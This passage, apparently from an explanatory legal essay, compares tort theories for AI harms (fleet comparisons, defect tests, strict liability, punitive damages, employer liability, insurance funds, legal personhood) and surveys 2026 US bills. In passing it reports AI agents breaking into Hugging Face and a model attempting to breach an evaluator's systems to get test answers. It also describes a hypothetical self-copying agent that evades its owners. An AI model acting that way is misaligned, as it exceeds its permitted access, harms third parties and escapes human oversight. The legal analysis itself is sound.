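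Comparing a machine's safety with that of people doing the same work would spare courts from having to work out why a neural network turned a vehicle left. It would also encourage companies to replace dangerous drivers with safer machines. But the comparison requires good data about people, which may not exist. It could also be unfair, because robots may work on easier routes than human couriers or stop when it snows.

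Herbosch thinks that outperforming people should not be enough for an AI system to meet the legal standard. A doctor may be careless to use an outdated AI system that is better than most doctors but worse than other readily available systems. If the law requires only better-than-human performance, developers have little reason to improve their systems once they reach that level. Herbosch would still let courts consider a human alternative. If people can do a job more safely at a reasonable cost, the safer design may be one without AI.

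### Treating a malfunction as the defect

Geistfeld is also the reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. The Institute's council and members must approve the project's drafts. In a separate article in July 2026, Geistfeld argued that the Institute's Third Restatement could make developers pay for every accident their systems were meant to prevent.

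Geistfeld's argument concerns what a manufacturer intends. An airbag's designer specifies the physical conditions in which it should inflate. If it inflates as specified and a passenger is still hurt, it has not departed from its design. An AI developer is more likely to specify the result, such as "do not crash", so every crash departs from what the developer intended and could count as a manufacturing defect. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because a developer that adds a safety goal becomes strictly liable whenever the system falls short of it.

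He would return to what he considers the original meaning of section 402A, the 1965 rule on strict liability. On his reading, a product is defective if it malfunctions in a way that frustrates consumers' expectations of safety. Consumers who have received an adequate warning expect a driverless car to keep steering, but not to avoid every crash. If it suddenly stops steering, it has malfunctioned, and the claimant should not have to find the faulty line of code.

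Courts could avoid the perfection tax more simply by distinguishing a manufacturer's goals from its design. Every toaster manufacturer intends its toasters not to start fires, but courts do not treat every toaster fire as a manufacturing defect. They could likewise treat "do not crash" as a goal rather than as part of the design.

Consumer expectations are also an unstable standard for new technology. People may expect too much of an AI system because of its advertising, or too little because they distrust it. Developers can lower expectations by issuing warnings, which an injured bystander will probably never have read.

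### A delivery robot injures a pedestrian

Suppose a delivery robot backs up to let a pushchair pass and knocks over a woman kneeling to tie her shoe. She breaks her hip. The robot's owner also developed its software.

The company's fleet of robots makes 100 million trips a year and injures ten people. Human couriers would injure 30 people over the same number of trips. The company tested its robots around people who were standing or walking, but not kneeling. Kneeling people were also labelled as luggage in some of its training images, although the company had told its contractor to check the labels.

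A slower reversing speed would have prevented this accident and would prevent two of the ten injuries each year. If the average injury costs $50,000, the change would save $100,000 a year. The resulting delays would cost the company $40,000.

| Test | Likely result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fleet performance | No defect | The robots injure a third as many people as couriers would, and the test allows half |
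| Reasonable alternative design | Defect | Spending $40,000 would prevent $100,000 of harm |
| Departure from the goal of hitting nobody | Defect | The robot hit somebody |
| Malfunction judged by consumer expectations | Uncertain | People may expect a robot to notice someone behind it, but not to avoid every collision |
| Poor training data as a manufacturing defect | Defect, if the wrong labels caused the collision | The company's care is irrelevant |
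| Control and knowledge | Probably a defect | The company controlled the speed, and the pedestrian could do little to protect herself |
| Negligence, with Abungu's approach to duty | A jury decides | It is foreseeable that a robot may injure a pedestrian |

The first three tests give different results because the fleet test compares the robot with a person, the alternative-design test with a slightly better robot, and the third with a perfect one. A robot can easily be safer than a human courier and still be more dangerous than it needs to be.

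The fleet test also differs from negligence law in assessing average performance rather than a particular act. A courier who steps backwards without looking and knocks somebody over may be liable even after twenty years without an accident. Under the fleet test, a robot could make the same mistake without its owner being liable. Geistfeld's comparison with a single driver does not remove this difference, because a human driver's good record is no defence to a careless act.

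A better defence of the fleet test is that more liability could keep companies from using safer machines. If this company went back to couriers, 20 more people would suffer injuries each year. But in this example, compensating all ten people injured by robots would cost $500,000 a year, or half a cent per trip, which is unlikely to decide whether the company uses robots.

The average injury rate can also fall while injuries to one group rise. Suppose six of the ten people injured by robots use wheelchairs, compared with three of the 30 whom couriers would injure. The robots then cut total injuries by two thirds but double the number of injured wheelchair users. A court that looked only at the total would miss a serious design problem.

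The fleet's record may also be too short to show that robots are safer than couriers. If robots were just as dangerous, there would still be about a 20 per cent chance of seeing no more than one injury in the first ten million trips. Three injuries in 30 million trips would be stronger evidence, because the chance of seeing so few would be about 2 per cent. A major software update would weaken the evidence again, as with Waymo's recalls.

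The method in *Operational Agency* could help the pedestrian prove negligence. Suppose the robot's log shows that it estimated a 20 per cent chance that the object behind it was a person, and the company's engineers had allowed it to reverse whenever the estimate was below 25 per cent. The jury could then judge the engineers' decision to set the limit there. It would need to know how often robots gave similar estimates for suitcases and bins, since a much lower limit might leave the robots stuck on the pavement.

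Two changes to the facts would make the pedestrian's case much weaker. If slower reversing cost $400,000 a year, it would no longer be a reasonable alternative, and a jury would be less likely to find the company careless. If the training labels were correct, she could not use Herbosch's manufacturing theory. She would then probably have to bear the cost of her broken hip herself, although she had done nothing wrong, unless a court treated the collision as a malfunction or held the company to its goal of hitting nobody.

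## Proposals for liability without proof of fault or defect

Several scholars would make the delivery company pay for the pedestrian's broken hip even if the company was careful and nobody could identify a defect in its robot. They borrow from older rules that hold people liable, however careful they were, for harm caused by their explosives, wild animals or employees.

### AI as an abnormally dangerous activity

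A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for damage from flying debris even if it took every reasonable precaution. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at Touro University, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the same rule should apply to developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Renee Henson, a law professor at the University of Missouri, has also proposed applying it to AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Porcaro (2026) took up the idea in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*.

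Section 520 of the Second Restatement lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

- how likely it is to cause harm
- how serious the harm would probably be
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its danger outweighs its value to the community

A 2010 volume of the Third Restatement reduces these to two requirements. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

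The factor about reasonable care is the most difficult for AI. In 1979 a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car in a yard near Chicago, and the yard's owner sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. In Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid (1990), Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability, reasoning that negligence law was enough because careful maintenance and handling could have prevented the leak.

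Porcaro calls the Hugging Face breach a "perfect example" because OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards. On Posner's reasoning, it is a poor example because better safeguards might have prevented it, which weakens the argument that OpenAI's activity is dangerous even with care. An escape from a well-guarded test would support Porcaro's argument better. He mentions that a model tried to breach the UK AI Security Institute's own systems during an evaluation while looking for answers to an impossible task.

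Developers can also argue that AI is in common use. Driving is dangerous even for careful drivers, but because so many people drive, courts don't treat it as abnormally dangerous. Weil could reply that few companies train frontier models, just as few people handle dynamite. But the commentary to the Third Restatement counts gas mains as common even where a single company runs them, because they reach most buildings. A court could treat a widely used AI model the same way.

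Even if a court accepted that AI is abnormally dangerous, the doctrine covers only harm to people and property. Porcaro admits that this limit is a problem for claims over data theft and financial loss, but thinks courts might extend the doctrine, especially when a cyberattack has physical effects. Harm from an attack that shuts off a hospital's power could qualify under the existing rule, but the cost of investigating the Hugging Face breach probably would not.

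Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity also requires that the harm result from the danger that makes the activity abnormal. In Foster v. Preston Mill (1954), blasting more than two miles from a Washington State farm frightened mother mink, which killed their kittens. The state's supreme court refused to apply strict liability, because blasting is abnormally dangerous for its debris and shock waves, not for frightening mink. If AI counted as abnormally dangerous because it can attack power stations, the doctrine would not cover the harm from an agent booking the wrong hotel room.

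A statute could remove some of these doubts. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. The bill would exempt start-ups and businesses that only deploy models. According to the institute's summary, it would also ban forced arbitration and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. The bill would probably not help the injured pedestrian either, because it is limited to catastrophes.

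### Causation, misuse and open models

Under strict liability, a claimant must still prove causation but not carelessness, which makes some cases much easier. If strict liability covered financial loss, a user of the booking agent would have to show only that the agent caused her loss, not that the faulty update did. The provider would pay for all 3,000 failures, including the 2,000 that would have happened without the update.

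In other cases strict liability helps very little. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide would still have to show that the chatbot caused the death, and a company hacked by an AI agent would still have to find out whose agent it was.

The causal question is also difficult when a criminal misuses a model. In 1973 thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage and blew it up to hide their theft. In Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund (1978), the Supreme Court of Alaska still held that the companies responsible for the store were strictly liable. A court that followed this decision might hold a developer liable for an attack by someone who had removed the safeguards from its published model.

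That would be a heavy burden on developers who publish their models' weights, because they cannot monitor or withdraw the copies and may earn nothing from them. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) lists harm to open-source AI among the idea's possible disadvantages. *Stop Losing on AI Liability* (From the New World) argues for separating users' liability from researchers' and for judging safety by application, as regulators do with blenders. This would protect open research, but it would leave the victim of an anonymous attacker with nobody to sue.

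The causation requirement gives developers of open models some protection. If the attacker could have done the same damage with other free models, the developer can argue that publishing this one made no difference. That argument is much weaker for a company that publishes the first model able to carry out such an attack. Strict liability would therefore discourage publishing unusually dangerous models more than publishing models similar to existing ones.

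### The effect on useful AI

Under negligence law, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has no financial reason to limit a risky activity. The economist Steven Shavell made this point in 1980 about accidents in general. Suppose each test of a hacking agent is worth $2,000 to its developer and, even with reasonable care, causes other people an average of $3,000 in harm. A careful developer will run the test under negligence law but not under strict liability, because it would then lose an average of $1,000 per test.

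Critics object that strict liability would also stop useful projects. The Institute for Law & AI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This reply does not account for Herbosch's point that developers do not receive all the benefits. If a model produces $100 million of benefits and $30 million of harm, society gains $70 million. But if the developer receives only $20 million of the benefits, strict liability makes the project unprofitable.

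The same is true of the developer's other costs, such as electricity. The developer pays full price for it even though users receive most of the benefit, and nobody expects the power company to supply it free. If a valuable model cannot cover its costs, a public subsidy would spread them among taxpayers instead of leaving them with the people who are injured.

### Punitive damages for uninsurable disasters

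Liability gives a developer little reason to prevent a disaster too large for it to pay for. A company worth $50 billion loses everything whether it causes $50 billion of harm or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to care how far the harm exceeds $50 billion. In Noema, Weil gives the example of a system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy.

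Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes charging for this risk earlier. When a developer's conduct leads to a smaller accident and also risked a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages to the award. Suppose the conduct has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion of harm that nobody could pay for, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a smaller accident that a court can compensate. The extra award should be

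(0.000001 × $1 trillion) / 0.001 = $1 million / 0.001 = $1 billion

The developer then expects to pay 0.001 × $1 billion, or $1 million, which equals the expected loss from the catastrophe.

Suppose the smaller accident would cause $10 million of harm. Without punitive damages, the developer expects to pay only $10,000 for it. Two possible precautions, each costing $200,000, illustrate the effect of adding punitive damages.

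| Precaution | Expected harm it prevents | Saving to the developer without punitive damages | Saving with the extra $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger containment, which halves both risks | $505,000 | $5,000 | $505,000 |
| A filter that stops only the smaller accident | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,010,000 |

The extra award makes containment worthwhile for the developer, but it makes the filter even more attractive. The filter prevents the accidents that would lead to lawsuits and leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged. Weil recognises that companies might prevent these smaller accidents without becoming much safer. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller accident would also reduce the larger risk. A developer would then owe no punitive damages for an accident that a cheap filter could have prevented.

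A court would then have to estimate how a precaution affects the probability of something that has never happened. If the true chance of catastrophe were one in 100,000, the award should be $10 billion. The award should also be larger if some accidents never lead to a successful claim. Regulators also make rough estimates of the risk of rare disasters, but a jury would have to make one for a single defendant after a single accident.

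American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and many states cap them, as Florida does in cases like Tesla's. A legislature could change those rules, but not the constitutional limits. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the US Supreme Court suggested that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and Weil's award would be 100 times the compensation. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the court also barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case. A civil penalty paid to the state might avoid some of these limits.

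A developer must also be able to pay the award. If its assets and insurance come to only $100 million, the threat of a $1 billion award gives it about a tenth of the intended incentive. Weil's proposal therefore needs insurance.

### Treating algorithms as employees

Employers are vicariously liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if they chose and supervised those employees carefully. Mihailis Diamantis of the University of Iowa proposes extending this rule to algorithms in his 2023 article Employed Algorithms. An algorithm would count as a company's employee for purposes of liability if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it.

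If the court judged the robot as it would judge a careless courier, the company would be liable as the employer, and the pedestrian would not need to prove that the software was flawed or that an engineer had been careless.

Vicarious liability still requires the employee to have done something wrong. Under Diamantis's approach, a court would therefore look for fault in the machine rather than the company. That works well when the machine does a person's job, but there may be no suitable comparison for an agent that makes thousands of trades a second. A person who failed to recognise a kneeling woman would be careless. It is less clear whether a court should find a machine at fault if it makes this mistake but hardly ever makes the ones people make.

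Employers also escape liability when an employee acts outside the job, but courts have sometimes defined the job broadly. In Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship turned valves in a New York dry dock, damaging the dock and the ship. A federal appeals court held the government liable because damage by sailors coming and going was a foreseeable risk of keeping a ship there. By that reasoning, hacking an outside company to solve a hacking test would probably count as part of the agents' job, regardless of OpenAI's instructions.

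Some wrongs require intent or knowledge, which a program may not have. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School call AI programs "risky agents without intentions" in a 2024 article. They propose that the law judge these programs by objective standards of behaviour and hold the people and companies that use them to those standards. A company should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with a program. If a person broke into a server to steal test answers, a court would readily infer that they meant to enter it. Applying the same inference to an agent would supply the intent missing from the computer-crime claim against OpenAI. The inference is easier to defend in a claim for compensation than in a criminal case, because criminal punishment usually depends on what a human knew.

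### Shared liability among makers

When several companies contribute to one product, the victim may be unable to show whose part failed. In 2014 David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, proposed that the makers of a driverless car share strict liability for accidents that nobody can explain. He based this on common enterprise liability, under which companies pursuing a common goal can share responsibility. The victim could recover full damages from any one of them, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves.

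Suppose a driverless car hits a cyclist and the crash destroys the evidence of whether the camera, the map or the driving software failed. Under Vladeck's rule, the cyclist would not have to identify which one it was. However, a careful camera maker may have to pay for a bankrupt software company's mistake. Companies can spread that risk in advance through contracts and insurance. The rule is less suitable for the hotel booking, because the hotel and the agent's provider are not making a product together.

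Porcaro suggests something similar for abnormally dangerous AI, where the company hosting a model and the person using it would each be liable for the whole loss. Kahn notes that strict liability might encourage AI companies to take over their customers' businesses. Suppose a developer licenses its model to a tax adviser for $2 million a year and expects $3 million of claims. It can raise the price, but it may not know which advisers check the model's work, so it might prefer to offer tax advice itself with staff it can supervise. The Future of Life Institute's bill could strengthen this incentive by voiding contracts that make other companies cover a frontier developer's liability.

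If liability applied only after release, developers might also keep their best models for internal use to avoid claims from customers. A rule covering both internal use and released models would remove that incentive, and would have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Insurance and compensation funds

A right to compensation is worth little against a bankrupt company. Weil's current proposal combines strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge more for weak ones.

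Insurance cannot replace liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) points out that if companies do not expect to pay for the harm they cause, premiums will no longer reflect the risk. If a law required every developer to insure against claims that victims could never win, the policies would be cheap and would do little to improve safety.

The American nuclear industry shows how insurance can cover very large accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor operator must buy private insurance, and after a severe accident all operators contribute to a shared pool. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the act caps the industry's liability at about that amount, so victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above it. AI developers could form a similar pool, and its members would have reason to monitor one another's safety practices.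 But a similar cap would mean that developers were not liable for the full harm of the worst accidents, which is the problem Weil's punitive damages are meant to solve.

A compensation fund goes further by paying victims without a lawsuit. Since 1988 an American fund has compensated people injured by certain vaccines, using a tax on each dose. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness or a defect. If a listed injury appears within a set time, the vaccine is presumed to be the cause.

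A fund could solve the problem of the faulty booking update by compensating every affected user without anyone having to work out which failures the update caused. With 3,000 failures of $300 each in 100,000 bookings, this would require a charge of $9 per booking. But if every provider paid the same $9, none would save money by testing its updates. Basing the charge on each provider's own record would preserve that incentive. This provider's charge would have risen from $6 before the update, when 2 per cent of bookings failed, to $9 afterwards. The fund would also need a way to reject claims from users who had changed their minds about a hotel.

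Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) calls for more research into combining several approaches to liability for AI agents. The numbers above support a combination, because a fund compensates people whom lawsuits would leave uncompensated, while liability gives companies a stronger reason to prevent accidents.

### Legal personality and ownerless agents

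In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. It also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. More than 150 experts opposed electronic personhood in a 2018 open letter, and in 2020 Parliament decided that AI systems did not need legal personality.

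A legal person can own property and be a defendant in court. Making a delivery robot a legal person would help the injured pedestrian only if the robot had money or insurance. If it had neither, the owner could avoid paying by blaming the robot. Vladeck also considered making driverless cars legal persons, but with insurance of their own. Most of the benefit to victims would then come from the insurance, which the law can require the owner to buy without making the car a legal person. The Future of Life Institute's bill rejects legal personhood for AI and does not let a developer escape liability because a model acted on its own.

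Legal personality might be more useful for an agent without an owner. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (2026), P.A. Lopez, founder of the AI Rights Institute, describes a hypothetical agent called Lucy that copies itself to a rented server and controls its own cryptocurrency wallet. Lopez says nobody has documented such a system, but current technology could produce one. Several victims could know that Lucy had harmed them but not know whom to sue.

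Maritime law offers a precedent for suing an object rather than its owner. When a ship damages another vessel, the victim can often bring a claim against the ship, and a court can seize and sell it even if the owner stays abroad. This remedy may not work as well against an AI agent, because the court may be unable to seize a digital wallet whose password only the agent has, and the agent may have copied itself to another country before the hearing.

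Somebody would still have built or launched most ownerless agents. A tiger's keeper remains liable after the tiger escapes, and courts could likewise hold that person liable for a runaway agent. Finding the person is the harder problem. The Agent Name Service, a project the Linux Foundation launched in November 2026, is meant to let people identify who is behind an agent, much as existing systems do for websites. Registration will help identify companies that want others to trust their agents, but it will help much less with criminals who launch agents anonymously.

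For the remaining cases, a compensation fund is more practical than legal personality. In Britain, motor insurers pay for the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. AI developers and hosting companies could pay for a similar body. It would compensate victims without requiring a court to catch Lucy, although it would not stop her.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

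*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration favoured lawsuits over new rules as a way to make AI companies careful. Experts doubted that existing law covered agents acting outside their makers' control. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) supports liability but objects to using it as an argument against regulation. That objection is sound for disasters too large for any company to pay for, since the threat of a lawsuit cannot fully prevent them.

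Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that existing law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for agents' actions, especially for computer crimes that no human intended. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy then proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal computer-crime law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that both operators and developers of agents could face civil and criminal liability for hacking.

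The bill still requires fault. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. The rule for developers would make a case like Hugging Face's much easier, because OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking ability and could hardly deny knowing about it. The dispute would be about whether its precautions were reasonable.

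The CLAIM Act, a draft that Representative Lori Trahan released on 7 October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers whose agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", as Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December. Such standards could help a court decide whether a developer had been careful, but on their own they do not compensate people harmed by a developer that met them.

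The draft SAFE AI Act comes closer to liability without fault. Hashim and colleagues say it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Such a rule would suit the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's insistence that it never intended the attack would support a claim against it. The rule would not cover customers, who would have to rely on their contracts and existing law. It could also lead to disputes over whose intention counts. If a criminal orders an agent to rob a bank, the criminal intends the robbery but the developer does not, and a court would have to decide whether the developer is liable. This question matters most to developers of open models.

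The bill's sponsors published an outline on 19 November and were still asking for comments. Representative Sara Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If Congress passed it on those terms, a state could still adopt strict liability for catastrophic harm or require developers to carry insurance.
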